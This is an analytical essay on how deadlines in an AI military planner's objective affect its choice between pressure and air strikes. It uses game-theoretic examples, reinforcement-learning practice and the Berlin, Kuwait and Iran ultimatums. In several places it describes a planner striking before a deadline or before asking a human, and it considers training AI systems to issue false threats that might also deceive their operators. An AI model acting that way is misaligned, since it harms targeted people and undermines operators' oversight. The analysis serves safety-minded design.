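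If delay does no harm, a negotiator gains by holding back an offer until the other side has no time to make a counteroffer. Reputation is another reason to wait. In Jack Fanning's *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines*, each side suspects that the other may be an obstinate type that will never lower its demand. A reasonable negotiator can profit from this suspicion by imitating an obstinate one, but loses the advantage by conceding anything, so both sides hold out. If they are also unsure exactly when the deadline will arrive, they risk waiting too long and losing a deal that both wanted.

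A planner with an all-or-nothing objective won't back down before its internal deadline, but the target may mistake it for another bluffer. Showing the target the objective would correct this mistake, but would also reveal the date when the planner will stop holding out.

Less time doesn't necessarily bring a faster agreement. Karagözoğlu and Kocher, in *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* (2019), gave pairs of negotiators different amounts of time. Pairs with less time made similar opening proposals, concessions and settlements, but more of them failed to agree. Among those that did agree, last-moment deals were more common. Time pressure increased failures most among pairs that started far apart, as the two sides in an international crisis usually do.

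A target that plans to concede late can look like one that will never concede. Fatima and colleagues describe a standard rule for negotiating software. If an agent begins with no concession, the share of its total concession it has made by time *t* is (*t*/*T*)^(1/ψ), where *T* is the deadline. When ψ is well below 1, the agent concedes very little until just before the deadline. If ψ is 0.02 and the deadline is day 100, it has made half a percent of its concession by day 90, 8 percent by day 95 and about 60 percent by day 99. An observer on day 90 could reasonably conclude that negotiation had failed.

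### Striking before the target concedes

Late escalation and late concession are dangerous together. The planner calculates its best moment to strike from the target's behaviour so far, and that moment may fall just before the target would have given in.

Suppose the ten-turn campaign from earlier differs only on the last turn. Pressure still works 10 percent of the time on each of the first nine turns, but on the tenth the garrison concedes 80 percent of the time, as long as nobody has bombed it. A planner that knows this never strikes. With two turns left, it can expect compliance 82 percent of the time and a score of 82. A planner that expects pressure to work 10 percent of the time on every turn strikes on the ninth turn and, if that fails, on the tenth. It gets compliance 75 percent of the time, and its score averages 30 after the penalties for striking.

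More experience would not correct the error. The estimate fits the first eight turns perfectly, but the planner strikes on the ninth turn of every campaign, so it has no data on what an unbombed garrison does on the tenth. The mistake would show up in the data only if someone made the planner wait, in a simulation or a real campaign.

The example assumes that the garrison doesn't see the strike coming. If its leaders know that the planner will strike on the ninth turn, they have a reason to concede on the eighth, and the effective deadline is just one turn earlier. A strike does the most damage when it comes before the date the target expected, which can easily happen if the planner's internal deadline is earlier than the one it announced. The example also assumes that bombing makes the target stop considering a voluntary concession, but it might frighten a wavering government into agreeing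 sooner. Laboratory experiments can't settle which effect is right, because they don't expose participants to real attacks.

### Should the planner reveal its internal deadline?

The garrison in the earlier example needed 20 days to leave and had been told its deadline was day 30, but the planner's internal deadline was day 25. Telling the garrison about the day 25 deadline gives it a reason to start leaving in time, which suits both sides.

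The garrison can also infer from the deadline that the threat for day 30 is empty, because the planner has no reason to bomb anyone after day 25. A garrison that can get through day 25 is safe, unless people overrule the planner.

Whether a planner benefits from disclosing its objective depends on how likely the target already thought a strike was. In the example at the start of this section, if withdrawal removes all danger, the occupier leaves when it puts the chance of a strike above 20 percent. If it guesses 40 percent, it will leave anyway, so the planner gains nothing by revealing its objective, and loses the concession if the objective shows that the planner would never strike. If the occupier guesses 10 percent, it will stay. A planner that would strike should then reveal its objective, since this could get the garrison out without any bombing.

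Research on ordinary negotiations is more favourable to disclosure. The experiment in *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* varied whether negotiators were under time pressure, whether the other side knew, and how good each side's alternatives to a deal were. Negotiators did better when they revealed their deadlines, even if their alternatives were poor. Most people expect the opposite, because they think a deadline puts pressure only on them. But if a seller has to leave at five, the buyer also has only until five to make a deal, and a buyer who knows this has a reason to hurry.

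Francesca Gino and Don Moore gave the same advice in a 2008 paper. Many Co-Authors' *Living #140* records where that paper's data came from. It is part of a project on Gino's joint work that began after other researchers accused her of fabricating data elsewhere. The idea does not depend on the 2008 paper alone, because Moore had already made the case as sole author in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines* (2004).

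The bigger difficulty is applying the advice to coercion, because an occupier who misses the deadline keeps the province, whereas a buyer loses the purchase. The end of the talks therefore has to hurt the target too, which again requires the planner to be ready to strike.

A target may infer a secret deadline from the planner's offers. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) models a negotiation in which only the side making the offers knows the deadline. In one version of the outcome, that side repeats its preferred offer until the final period, then considers offering what the other side wants. Making that offer reveals the deadline. Similarly, an attentive garrison would suspect a deadline if a planner held firm for 24 days and then suddenly became generous.

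The planner must also decide how long a deadline to announce. *Ultimatum Deadlines* studies offers that expire, such as a job offer to someone still looking at other jobs. The recipient rejects any offer with a deadline shorter than some minimum. If the proposer knows what the recipient knows, it does best to set exactly that minimum, but if it is uncertain about the recipient, a longer deadline is usually better. A planner that is unsure whether a garrison needs 15 days or 20 has a similar reason to allow extra time, although the garrison can't look for competing offers as a job seeker can.

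### Berlin, Kuwait and Iran

| Deadline | Demand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May 1959 | Western powers accept a new status for West Berlin | The deadline lapsed and Western troops stayed |
| 15 January 1991 | Iraq leaves Kuwait | Bombing began on 17 January, and Iraqi forces were out by the end of February |
| June 2025 | Iran accepts a nuclear deal within 60 days | Israel attacked on 13 June, and American strikes followed that month |
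| 23 March 2026 | Iran reopens the Strait of Hormuz within 48 hours | Extended by five days, then to 6 April, then to 7 April |
| 7 April 2026 | The same | Two-week ceasefire, later extended without a date |
| 17 August 2026 | Both sides reach a final peace agreement within 60 days | The deadline expired with the two sides further apart |

In November 1958, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the United States, Britain and France six months to agree that West Berlin should become a demilitarised "free city". If they refused, he would sign a treaty with East Germany and give it control of the routes into the city. The date passed while the four powers' foreign ministers were holding talks in Geneva. One reading is that the Western governments called a bluff. Another is that Khrushchev mainly wanted negotiations, and the deadline brought them about, along with an invitation to visit the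 United States. He set a second deadline in 1961 but dropped that one too, two months after East Germany had built the Berlin Wall, which solved his most urgent problem by stopping the flight of East Germans to the West.

The United Nations Security Council gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait and authorised "all necessary means" if it stayed. Saddam Hussein may have doubted that the United States would accept heavy casualties. He may also have thought that retreat would endanger him more at home than a war would, or that the coalition would come after him even if he left. In that last case, a more convincing threat would not have helped, because he had no reason to believe that leaving would make him safe.

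American officials called a partial withdrawal the "nightmare scenario" because it might have split the coalition. Saddam never tried it, but in late February, after five weeks of bombing, Iraq accepted a Soviet plan to leave Kuwait over 21 days. President George H. W. Bush demanded instead that the withdrawal begin by noon the next day and finish within a week, and the ground war started on 24 February. Iraq may have been stalling to save its army, or it may have been making a real concession too slowly for the coalition's timetable, and the two would have been hard to tell apart at the time.

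In spring 2025, President Donald Trump gave Iran 60 days to reach a nuclear agreement, and Israel attacked once the 60 days had passed. The White House then said that Trump would decide within two weeks whether to bomb Iran. Madhani, Weissert and Boak (2026) recall in *How Trump went from threatening Iran's annihilation* that he ordered the strikes before the two weeks were up.

After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Trump repeatedly postponed the deadlines he set. On 21 March, he gave Iran 48 hours to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers, or lose its power plants. Bedayn (2026), in *3 times Trump has given Iran deadlines and then delayed them*, reports that he postponed the strikes 12 hours before the deadline, saying that talks were going well, and then postponed them twice more while the threats grew. On 7 April he warned that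 a "whole civilization will die tonight". According to Good Morning America's *Iran war* (2026), Iran responded by breaking off ceasefire talks. About 90 minutes before the deadline, Trump announced a two-week ceasefire on condition that Iran open the strait.

The White House said military success had created "maximum leverage" and an opening for peace. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, called the outcome "a history-changing win for Iran" because the plan let Iran charge ships for using the strait. Madhani and colleagues suggest that Trump backed down because escalation risked the kind of endless war he had promised to avoid. A retired Marine intelligence officer told them that securing the strait could take 30,000 to 45,000 troops, and that the United States should be ready to stay for 20 years.

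Pakistan's role suggests a fourth reading. Its prime minister had asked Trump for two more weeks and asked Iran to open the strait for the same two weeks. Each side could then take a small step that made it awkward for the other to refuse the next one. This gained time but did not secure compliance. Two weeks later the strait was still in dispute, the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Trump had extended the ceasefire without naming a new date.

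In June the two governments signed an interim deal that gave them 60 days to negotiate a permanent one. This deadline bound both sides, so it was more like the deadlines in the bargaining models than an ultimatum. Fighting resumed within weeks. ABC30's *60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring* (2026) describes both sides on the final day as unwilling to compromise and hoping the other would give in first. Iran's economy was suffering under the blockade, while Trump faced rising fuel prices and congressional elections in November.

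Iran could see the American electoral calendar and may have treated it as Trump's internal deadline. If so, waiting was reasonable, but the United States did not surrender. By then Trump had largely stopped setting dates. In July, *They Better Behave* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that he was threatening power plants and bridges but declined to give a deadline. After the elections, he said he was in no rush to make major decisions about renewed fighting before January (de Guzman, *‘We’ve Got Time’*, 2026). The blockade could keep up the pressure without a deadline.

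These episodes probably weakened the American threats in two ways. Each postponement made it look less likely that defiance would bring an attack, and the strikes of June 2025 and February 2026, both during periods of negotiation, made it look less likely that cooperation would prevent one. Bedayn quotes Mojtaba Ferdousi Pour, the head of Iran's diplomatic mission in Cairo, as saying that Iran no longer trusted the Trump administration and wanted "guarantees that we won't be attacked again". As in the earlier example, a target complies because an attack is more likely if it defies than if it cooperates, and that difference had shrunk.

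The postponements can also be defended because they kept the power plants standing and gave mediators time to produce two agreements, though both were short-lived. Trump could move a deadline with a social media post, but an AI planner whose objective fixed the deadline at 8 p.m. on 7 April would have spent the last few hours choosing between a strike and a hurried deal.

### Threats that leave no record

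The public cases are a poor sample of all compellent threats. When a government gives in to a private threat from an ambassador, both have good reason to keep it secret. Leaders also tend to set public deadlines after private pressure has failed, so those deadlines go mostly to stubborn targets.

The bias can be large. Suppose a powerful state makes 100 private demands and 60 targets comply at once. It gives the other 40 a public deadline, and 10 of them comply. A historian who counts only public deadlines finds a success rate of 25 percent, although 70 of the 100 demands worked. Some failures also go unrecorded, because a state that privately threatens a neighbour and then backs down won't publicise it. If there were 30 such failures in addition to the 100 demands, the true success rate would be 54 percent.

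Even the visible cases are hard to count. The deadlines of March and April 2026 could be one ultimatum with three extensions or four failed ultimatums. If the ceasefire counts as compliance, they could also be a late success.

Many of the successes of patient pressure are missing from this record. A planner that learned from it would probably underestimate how often such pressure works, and so might start striking too early.

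## Can a deadline be made soft without losing its force?

A planner with a hard deadline escalates late because its objective gives no credit for a garrison that leaves on 2 June or for a province that is still at peace that day. The people who write the objective can change this in at least four ways. They can give some credit for late compliance, put a value on an unresolved situation, make the end of the campaign uncertain, or give partial credit when only part of the garrison leaves.

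In the strike-or-pressure example, compliance is worth 100. Each turn, pressure has a 10 percent chance of working, while a strike has a 50 percent chance but carries a penalty of 30. The planner strikes whenever *v*, the value of continuing after a failed turn, is below 25. Under a hard deadline, this happens in the last two turns.

### Credit for late compliance

A soft deadline is one after which success still earns credit, though less. Suppose compliance is worth 100*d* one turn after the deadline, 100*d*² two turns after, and so on, where *d* is a number between 0 and 1. A planner that reaches the deadline without success and keeps up the pressure can then expect

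*v* = 10*d* / (1 − 0.9*d*)

The 10*d* is the expected value of the first late turn, a 10 percent chance of 100*d*. Dividing by 1 − 0.9*d* adds in all the later turns, each of which happens only if pressure has failed again and is worth less than the one before. The result is above 25 when *d* is above 10/13, or about 0.77, so the late strike disappears if the credit falls by less than about 23 percent a turn. If the credit falls by 30 percent a turn, the planner strikes on the last turn before the deadline. If the credit falls by more than 47 percent, the planner strikes on the last two turns, as it would with a hard deadline.

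Late credit that runs out too soon creates another hard deadline. If the credit falls by only 10 percent a turn but stops after three late turns, the planner strikes on the last turn before the official deadline and again on the first turn after it. If the credit lasts four late turns, the planner doesn't strike. A large drop in credit does less harm than an early cutoff, because a planner that can earn 30 points for compliance at any later date has no reason to hurry.

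Engineers who build real-time computing systems have used curves like this for decades. According to *History of the Time/Utility Function, Utility Accrual Paradigm*, Douglas Jensen devised them in the 1970s to schedule the work of a missile-defence radar, and published them with Douglas Locke and Hide Tokuda in 1985. The curves, called time/utility functions, give the value of finishing a task at each possible time. A hard deadline is the special case in which the value is 1 up to the deadline and 0 afterwards. *Time/Utility Functions* points out that a task that misses its deadline usually still has some value, which may be positive or negative.

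Developers of language models use a similar curve to limit the length of answers. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a correct answer 1 point and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. It does not penalize length up to 16,384 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The penalty then grows steadily to a full point at 20,480 tokens, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens gets half a point. Adding this rule raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 38 to 41 percent. The developers had worried that a hard limit penalized sound reasoning for being long, much as a hard internal deadline penalizes a garrison that is leaving on schedule.

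These precedents lack an adversary. A radar task doesn't take longer because somebody has decided to tolerate lateness, but a garrison might.

Late credit makes the planner less punctual even if the garrison never finds out about it. The planner now relies on pressure alone, so the chance of compliance within ten turns falls from 89 percent to 65 percent. The other 35 percent of campaigns run past the deadline, for ten more turns on average. The example assigns no penalty to those extra turns of blockade, although they harm the people living under it.

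### A value for peace without a result

The objective can instead put a terminal value, *u*, on a situation that is unresolved but peaceful at the deadline. On the last turn, *v* then equals *u*, so the planner doesn't strike if *u* is above 25. If *u* is between 10 and 25, it strikes only on the last turn.

This threshold assumes that a planner whose strike has failed still receives *u* once the fighting stops. If any strike forfeits the credit, a terminal value of about 14 is enough, because the planner then has something to lose by striking. The credit also gives the planner less reason to report an unfinished withdrawal as a success.

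If the terminal value is too high, the planner may stop trying, for example when each turn of pressure carries a small penalty and the planner can also do nothing.

| Penalty for each turn of pressure | Terminal value above which the planner doesn't strike | Terminal value above which it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 80 |
| 4 | 35 | 60 |
| 6 | 40 | 40 |

The useful range is between the last two columns, and it shrinks as the penalty on pressure rises. At a penalty of 6, no range is left. The planner bombs the garrison below 40 and leaves it alone above that.

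### Is the date part of the task?

Reinforcement learning researchers often stop a training run after a fixed number of steps so that the agent can start again somewhere else. In the best-known work on terminal values, Pardo and colleagues argued that the right way to treat this time limit depends on whether it is part of the task.

If it does, the agent should receive the time remaining as part of its input. It then learns a value *v*(*s*, *T* − *t*) for each state *s* with *T* − *t* steps left, and counts nothing after *T*. If the limit is only a convenience of training, the agent should estimate what it would have earned by going on:

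*v*(*s*) = expected value of [rewards up to *T* + γ^(*T* − *t*) · *v*(*S*ₜ at the cut-off)]

The last term is the estimated value of the state in which the run stopped, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Researchers call the use of this estimate bootstrapping, because the agent uses one of its own estimates to improve another.

The one-legged robot that dived at the end of its run had learned under a time limit that really ended its task. Pardo and colleagues also trained a hopping robot with bootstrapping, in runs of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Diving at step 200 would have gained it a little distance but lost all the estimated reward from later steps.

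Much of the field continued to handle time limits incorrectly. The Farama Foundation, which maintains a widely used set of training environments, reports in *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* that it checked the four leading online tutorials for one common algorithm in July 2022 and found that only one handled them correctly. Its software now reports separately whether a run was "terminated" because the task was over or "truncated" because something outside the task cut it short. The foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the current rule, which is to estimate future value after a truncation but not after a termination. Newer software such as *rl-triton* (2026) applies the same rule, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction the most consequential detail in implementing these methods.

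An engineer can't tell from the rule whether 1 June is a termination or a truncation. If the engineer treats it as a termination, good practice is to give the planner an accurate clock, which lets it time its last strikes well. Most political deadlines look more like truncations, because the province, the garrison and the people in both will still be there on 2 June.

Bootstrapping also needs reliable estimates, as Pardo and colleagues acknowledge. A planner that has only seen campaigns stop on 1 June has no experience from which to estimate what follows. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of its answer, almost never discount it, and have hardly explored bootstrapping. A model trained this way is also unlikely to have learned a value for what comes after a deadline,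 so somebody would have to write one into its objective.

### An uncertain end

A planner cannot save its strike for the last turn if it doesn't know which turn that is. Suppose that after each failed turn the campaign continues with probability *s*, and otherwise ends with no credit. If the planner keeps up the pressure, the value of carrying on is

*v* = 10*s* / (1 − 0.9*s*)

This is the formula for late credit with *s* in place of *d*. A planner that maximises its expected score values a 90 percent chance of full credit the same as a guaranteed 90 percent of the credit, so the threshold is again about 0.77.

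When *s* is 0.9, a campaign in which nothing works lasts ten turns on average, *v* is 47, and the planner never strikes. When *s* is below about 0.77 (an average of 4.3 turns), *v* is under 25 on every turn and the planner strikes from the first turn.

| Length of campaign if nothing works | Best plan | Chance of at least one strike | Chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 turns | Press for 8 turns, then strike | 43% | 89% |
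| 10 turns on average | Press throughout | 0% | 53% |
| Exactly 4 turns | Press for 2 turns, then strike | 81% | 80% |
| 4 turns on average | Strike from the start | 100% | 80% |

A short random horizon therefore makes the planner escalate earlier, which makes the four-turn campaign more violent but no more successful. A long random horizon avoids violence, but nearly half of those campaigns end with the garrison still in place, some after a single turn.

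The end must also be unexpected. If the planner learns that this turn is the last, *v* drops to zero and it strikes. Governments seldom abandon a campaign without warning, and a planner that reads the news might notice a coming election or a shrinking budget. Hiding the clock has a similar weakness. Pardo and colleagues point out that a fixed limit seems random to an agent that can't see the time, but a planner with access to a calendar can work out the date.

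Language models differ in how they respond to a shorter random horizon. In the tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), models repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or betray an opponent, with a fixed chance that the game would end after each round. When that chance rose from 10 percent to 25 percent, Google's Gemini became less forgiving. After an opponent had exploited it, it returned to cooperation 1.7 percent of the time, down from 3.4 percent. At 75 percent, it betrayed its opponents unconditionally. OpenAI's models became more forgiving between 10 and 25 percent, contrary to the theory's prediction. A designer who chose a random horizon based on the formula would need to test it on the model that would do the planning.

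One test would compare a game that ends at random with one of the same expected length that ends at a known time. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) uses this design for a similar game. One version lasts exactly four rounds, and the other continues with probability 0.75 after each round, which also averages four. In the strike-or-pressure example, a planner would wait until the third turn in the first version and strike immediately in the second.

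Designers can also make the horizon depend on the planner's conduct. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each rule violation reduces the weight of everything that follows, multiplying it by exp(−λ*C*), where *C* is the size of the violation and λ sets how severe the reduction is. Suppose a failed strike has this effect in the campaign that lasts four turns on average. Reducing the chance of continuing from 75 percent to just under 70 percent is enough to make the planner press throughout, because striking was only slightly better to begin with. In campaigns averaging less than about 2.25 turns, the planner would strike even if a failed strike ended the campaign at once, because it expects few further turns anyway.

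### Credit for part of the garrison

A planner may gamble because its objective scores a garrison of 4,000 that has shrunk to 3,000 the same as one that hasn't moved. Suppose credit is instead proportional to the share of soldiers who have left, *x*, so that the planner has 100*x* points before the last turn. Pressure is then worth 10 + 90*x* and a strike 20 + 50*x*. Pressure is better if *x* is above one quarter, so once 1,000 soldiers have gone, the planner no longer strikes on the last turn. (This assumes that bombing wouldn't bring any of them back.)

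The garrison can exploit proportional credit. Suppose it offers to withdraw some soldiers if the planner ends the campaign. The planner accepts any offer worth more than continuing. With ten turns left, continuing is worth about 70, so the garrison would have to withdraw 2,800 soldiers. With one turn left, continuing is worth only 20, so withdrawing slightly more than 800 is enough. A garrison that understands the planner's objective will hold out until the last turn and then make a small concession.

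The designer could make small concessions worth less by squaring the share of soldiers who leave, so that the departure of half the garrison earns only 25 points. The planner would then insist on about 1,800 departures on the last turn, but it would also go back to striking on that turn unless half the garrison had already left. A curve that discourages token withdrawals brings back some of the gamble, and I can't see one that avoids both problems in this example.

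### Why would anyone comply with a soft deadline?

All four changes make the planner less willing to strike, and a target that knows about them has less to fear. The occupier in the earlier example leaves only if doing so lowers the chance of a strike by more than 20 percentage points, so it stays if it learns that the planner will never strike.

The calculations above don't account for this reaction, because they keep the chance that pressure works at 10 percent a turn. Suppose pressure works partly because the garrison fears something worse, and the chance falls to 5 percent a turn once the garrison learns that nothing worse is coming. The chance of compliance within ten turns then drops from 65 percent to 40 percent. The terminal value now has to be above 33 instead of 25, and late credit can fall by only 9 percent a turn instead of 23. Softening the objective has made pressure less effective,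 so the objective has to be even softer to prevent a strike.

How much force a deadline loses when it is made soft depends on why the pressure works. A soft deadline weakens a blockade only slightly, but it removes almost all the force from the threat of a single air strike.

One argument for a hard deadline is that it makes a threat more credible. *The Art of Commitment* describes an army that burns the bridge behind it. The enemy then knows the army can't retreat, and has to decide whether to advance into a certain fight. Schelling argues that governments often need to give up options in this way, because an opponent will otherwise expect them to reconsider and offer what his children called "one more chance." A hard deadline in a planner's objective could work the same way. If the garrison's leaders can inspect the objective and know that nobody will override it, they can be sure the strike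 is coming, so they leave and the planner never has to bomb anyone.

That argument depends on several conditions. Schelling says such an arrangement makes sense only if the other side understands the consequences and has control over itself. The garrison must also be able to leave in time and believe that leaving will keep it safe. If any of these conditions is not met, the planner carries out the strike.

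A government could move this occupier with only a 25 percent chance of a strike, but the planner's objective doesn't naturally produce an intermediate chance. If the planner reaches the last turn, it always strikes with a terminal value of 24 and never strikes with 26. To get a 25 percent chance, somebody would have to make the planner act at random or leave the decision to humans.

### A firm date in public, a soft one in the objective

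An obvious reply is that the target doesn't have to know the deadline is soft. The government can announce 1 June as a firm date while still giving the planner credit if peace comes on 2 June. The garrison then fears a strike, even though the planner has no reason to order one.

The threat is then a bluff, at least as far as the planner is concerned, and it loses value when a target calls it. Suppose an occupier will leave if it puts the chance of a strike at 20 percent or more. It thinks the government is equally likely to be bluffing or firm, and a firm government strikes 80 percent of the time when defied. The occupier therefore puts the chance of a strike at 40 percent and leaves. But if it has just watched another target defy the same government and go unpunished, the probability that the government is firm falls from 50 percent to about 17 percent, and the chance of a strike falls to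 about 13 percent, so the occupier stays. Repeated postponements seem to have weakened American deadlines for Iran in roughly this way.

A soft objective is also harder to keep secret in software than in a minister's head, because it is stored in a file that engineers, contractors and auditors may have to read. If the planner runs on a commercially available model, the adversary can buy access and test how the model behaves at deadlines in simulated crises. Even without a leak, a firm date can lose force if it becomes widely known that governments put soft objectives behind such dates. Suppose an occupier would have put the chance of a strike at 40 percent. If it now thinks there is an even chance that the objective is soft, it halves its estimate to 20 percent and no longer has a clear reason to leave.

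If the planner drafts the messages, it also has to state an intention it doesn't have. Many people would accept a government lying to an enemy to avoid a war, but they should be more worried about training an AI system to make false threats convincingly, because the same system reports to its own operators. It is uncertain whether the habit of deceiving would carry over to those reports, and the operators would have a hard time finding out.

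A firm public statement can also change the policy behind it. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy announced that any nuclear missile launched from Cuba would require "a full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union, although his defence policy called for responses in proportion to the provocation. *The Art of Commitment* argues that officials would probably have treated the speech as policy anyway, and that giving it must have made a full-scale war somewhat more likely. Giving an AI planner a soft objective doesn't prevent a strike if ministers feel bound by their announcement and order the strike themselves.

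In the most defensible version, the government doesn't lie. It says only that after 1 June it no longer promises to hold back, much as the ultimatum to Iraq left open when military operations might begin. The planner's objective rewards peace, and ministers decide whether to strike. The public statement is true, and the objective can be soft even if the target reads it. Schelling's problem remains, because the target may expect, perhaps rightly, that ministers will give it one more chance.

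### Who sets the value of peace?

A terminal value of 25 means that an unresolved but peaceful situation is worth a quarter as much as getting the garrison out. Choosing that value is a political judgement about how bad a stalemate is compared with a war. The leaders who will answer for the result should make that judgement, but an engineer may make it for them by leaving the field at zero.

Attaching numbers to such judgements has a military precedent. *Application QoS Based Time-Critical Machine-to-Machine Resource Management in BM/C2 Systems* (Jensen, 2004) describes an experimental tracker for AWACS surveillance aircraft, whose radar often produces more reports than the computer can process. The designers used thought experiments based on specialists' knowledge to give each kind of report a value from 10 to 6,000. When the computer could handle only about a third of the reports, the important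 tracks stayed nearly perfect. When it could handle about a tenth, it dropped only less important tracks. The designers could overload the system as often as they liked to check whether their values produced sensible results, but a government can run such tests only in simulated crises.

In the strike-or-pressure example, setting the value of peace too low can lose as many points as setting it too high. Suppose peace is really worth 40 but the objective values it at 20. The planner strikes on the last turn and gets a result worth 40, when pressure would have been worth 46. If peace is really worth 10 but the objective values it at 30, the planner presses and gets 19, when a strike would have been worth 25. Both mistakes lose 6 points, but a strike can't be undone. If the planner presses by mistake, the government still has a garrison to deal with but can change its mind. That is a reason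 to set the value too high rather than too low, as long as it isn't so high that the planner stops trying.

The leaders also need a margin for the planner's errors, because the threshold depends on the planner's estimate of how well a strike would work.

| Planner's estimate of a strike's chance of success | Terminal value needed to prevent a strike |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25 |
| 60% | 40 |
| 70% | 50 |
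| 80% | 57 |

A terminal value of 30 looks safe if strikes work half the time, but a planner that overestimates their chance of success at 60 percent will still strike. A larger penalty for strikes, or a rule that any strike forfeits the credit for peace, would provide more margin. Before the planner goes into use, its operators could run the same simulated campaign with different terminal values and estimates, and show the leaders which combinations lead to strikes.

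## Can a deadline depend on conditions, and what should happen when it expires?

A soft deadline weakens the threat because the garrison is spared whatever it does. A conditional deadline moves, pauses or lapses when something specified happens, so a garrison that has started to leave can be spared while one that hasn't moved remains under threat. Whoever writes the deadline has to decide what will move the date and what will happen by default if the garrison is still there when the date arrives. A rule that handles extensions well can still go badly wrong at that point.

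### What should move the date?

The most obvious reason to extend a deadline is verified progress, such as the police withdrawals that led NATO to hold off its air strikes on Yugoslavia in October 1998. If a garrison can get more time only by making verified progress toward leaving, it still has a reason to leave, because staying put is as dangerous as before. Extending the deadline regardless of progress weakens that reason.

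A coercer can also divide the demand into milestones, each with its own date. If a garrison of 4,000 needs 20 days to leave, the coercer could require 1,000 soldiers to leave every five days. The coercer then learns on day 5, instead of day 20, whether the withdrawal has begun.

Milestones change the planner's calculation too. In the strike-or-pressure example, a strike adds 40 percentage points to the chance of success and carries a penalty of 30, so it is never worthwhile for a prize of less than 75. A strike would therefore not be worthwhile for any of four milestones worth 25 each, provided that it can win only the current milestone and that missing that milestone doesn't forfeit the others. If missing the first milestone ends the campaign without credit, the planner has a hard deadline on day 5. The garrison may also meet the easy milestones first, for example by sending home cooks and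 clerks but keeping its artillery, so the early milestones should include something that matters.

A deadline's countdown can pause when the target can't comply or can't communicate. Snow may close the only road a garrison could use to withdraw, or a cyberattack may cut the line its commander was about to use to accept the terms. Without a pause, the planner could bomb people who are trying to do what it asked.

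One rule that combines extensions and pauses might look like this:

```
deadline = day 30   # for the garrison AND for the planner's score
limit    = day 60   # the deadline never moves past this day

every day:
    if the monitor confirms that the province is empty:
        end the campaign
        start counting the days the garrison stays away
    if the monitor confirms that the road or the phone line is out:
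        allow no strike today
        deadline = earlier of (deadline + 1 day) and limit

five days before the deadline:
    departures = soldiers who left in the past 5 days, minus arrivals
    if the monitor confirms at least 800 departures:
        deadline = earlier of (deadline + 5 days) and limit
    otherwise:
        send the monitor's report and all options to the named official

on the deadline, if the garrison is still there:
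    start nothing new until the named official decides in writing
```

Suppose the garrison starts leaving on day 20, at 200 soldiers a day. By the check on day 25, 1,000 have gone, and the deadline moves to day 35. Checks on days 30 and 35 move it to day 45, and the last soldiers leave on day 40. Without these extensions, the deadline would have expired on day 30 with half the garrison still in the province.

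The rule uses the same date for the garrison and for the planner's score, because extending only the announced deadline would leave the planner with the same reason to strike before day 30.

### How much does an extension help?

The prospect of an extension discourages a strike only if the planner expects to get the extension. In the strike-or-pressure example, a planner with five turns left can expect a score of 48.97. If it thinks on its last turn that it will get five more turns with probability *e*, then *v*, the value of carrying on after a failed turn, is 48.97*e*. The planner strikes when *v* is below 25, so it waits if *e* is above 25/48.97, or about 51 percent.

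It then strikes in the last two turns of the extension instead. The table shows a ten-turn campaign with one possible extension, and assumes that a failed strike doesn't affect the chance of an extension.

| Chance of a five-turn extension | When the planner strikes | Campaigns with at least one strike | Campaigns that end in compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Turns 9 and 10 | 43% | 89% |
| 40% | Turn 10, then turns 14 and 15 if it gets the extension | 39% | 87% |
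| 60% | Turns 14 and 15 | 15% | 82% |
| 100% | Turns 14 and 15 | 25% | 94% |

A single extension postpones the problem and reduces it, because pressure has more time to work before the planner abandons it. A guaranteed extension leads to more strikes than a 60 percent chance of one, because more campaigns reach turn 14.

If any strike forfeits the extension, a 28 percent chance of getting it is enough to prevent strikes before the first date. The planner never strikes if it expects each extension to have at least a 45 percent chance of leading to another. But an endless series of extensions amounts to no deadline, and both the garrison and the planner can work that out. The rule above avoids this with its limit on day 60, and a planner that expects to get nothing after then has a hard deadline again.

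When the extension depends on progress, the planner estimates *e* from what the garrison is doing. If soldiers are leaving at the required rate, *e* is close to 1 and the planner waits. If nobody has moved, *e* is close to 0 and the planner strikes on turns 9 and 10, as it would without the rule.

### Escalate, stop or ask

When the final date passes, a rule can escalate, stop, or return the decision to a named human. Automatic escalation gives the target the clearest reason to comply, but it also strikes a garrison that is one day from finishing its withdrawal, unless the rule's conditions cover that case.

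Requiring the planner to stop when the deadline expires can bring the violence forward, even though it looks safer. If the planner gets no credit for a campaign that stops peacefully, it still faces the original hard deadline and strikes in the last two turns, before the order to stop takes effect. A peaceful default therefore needs either some terminal value for an unresolved peace or a ban on unauthorised strikes before the deadline.

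With the third default, the planner's behaviour depends on the probabilities it assigns to the human's possible decisions. Suppose the official can grant five more turns, order one strike (worth 20 to the planner on average) or call off the campaign (worth nothing). If the planner assigns these probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 percent, *v* is 25.6, and it waits for the decision. If it assigns a 10 percent chance to more time and a 90 percent chance to calling off the campaign, *v* is about 5, and it strikes in the last two turns. An official's reputation for calling off campaigns may therefore give the planner a reason to strike before asking.

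The rule above stops the planner from starting anything new on the deadline, but it doesn't prevent a strike the day before. It needs another line under "every day" that forbids any strike without the named official's written approval.

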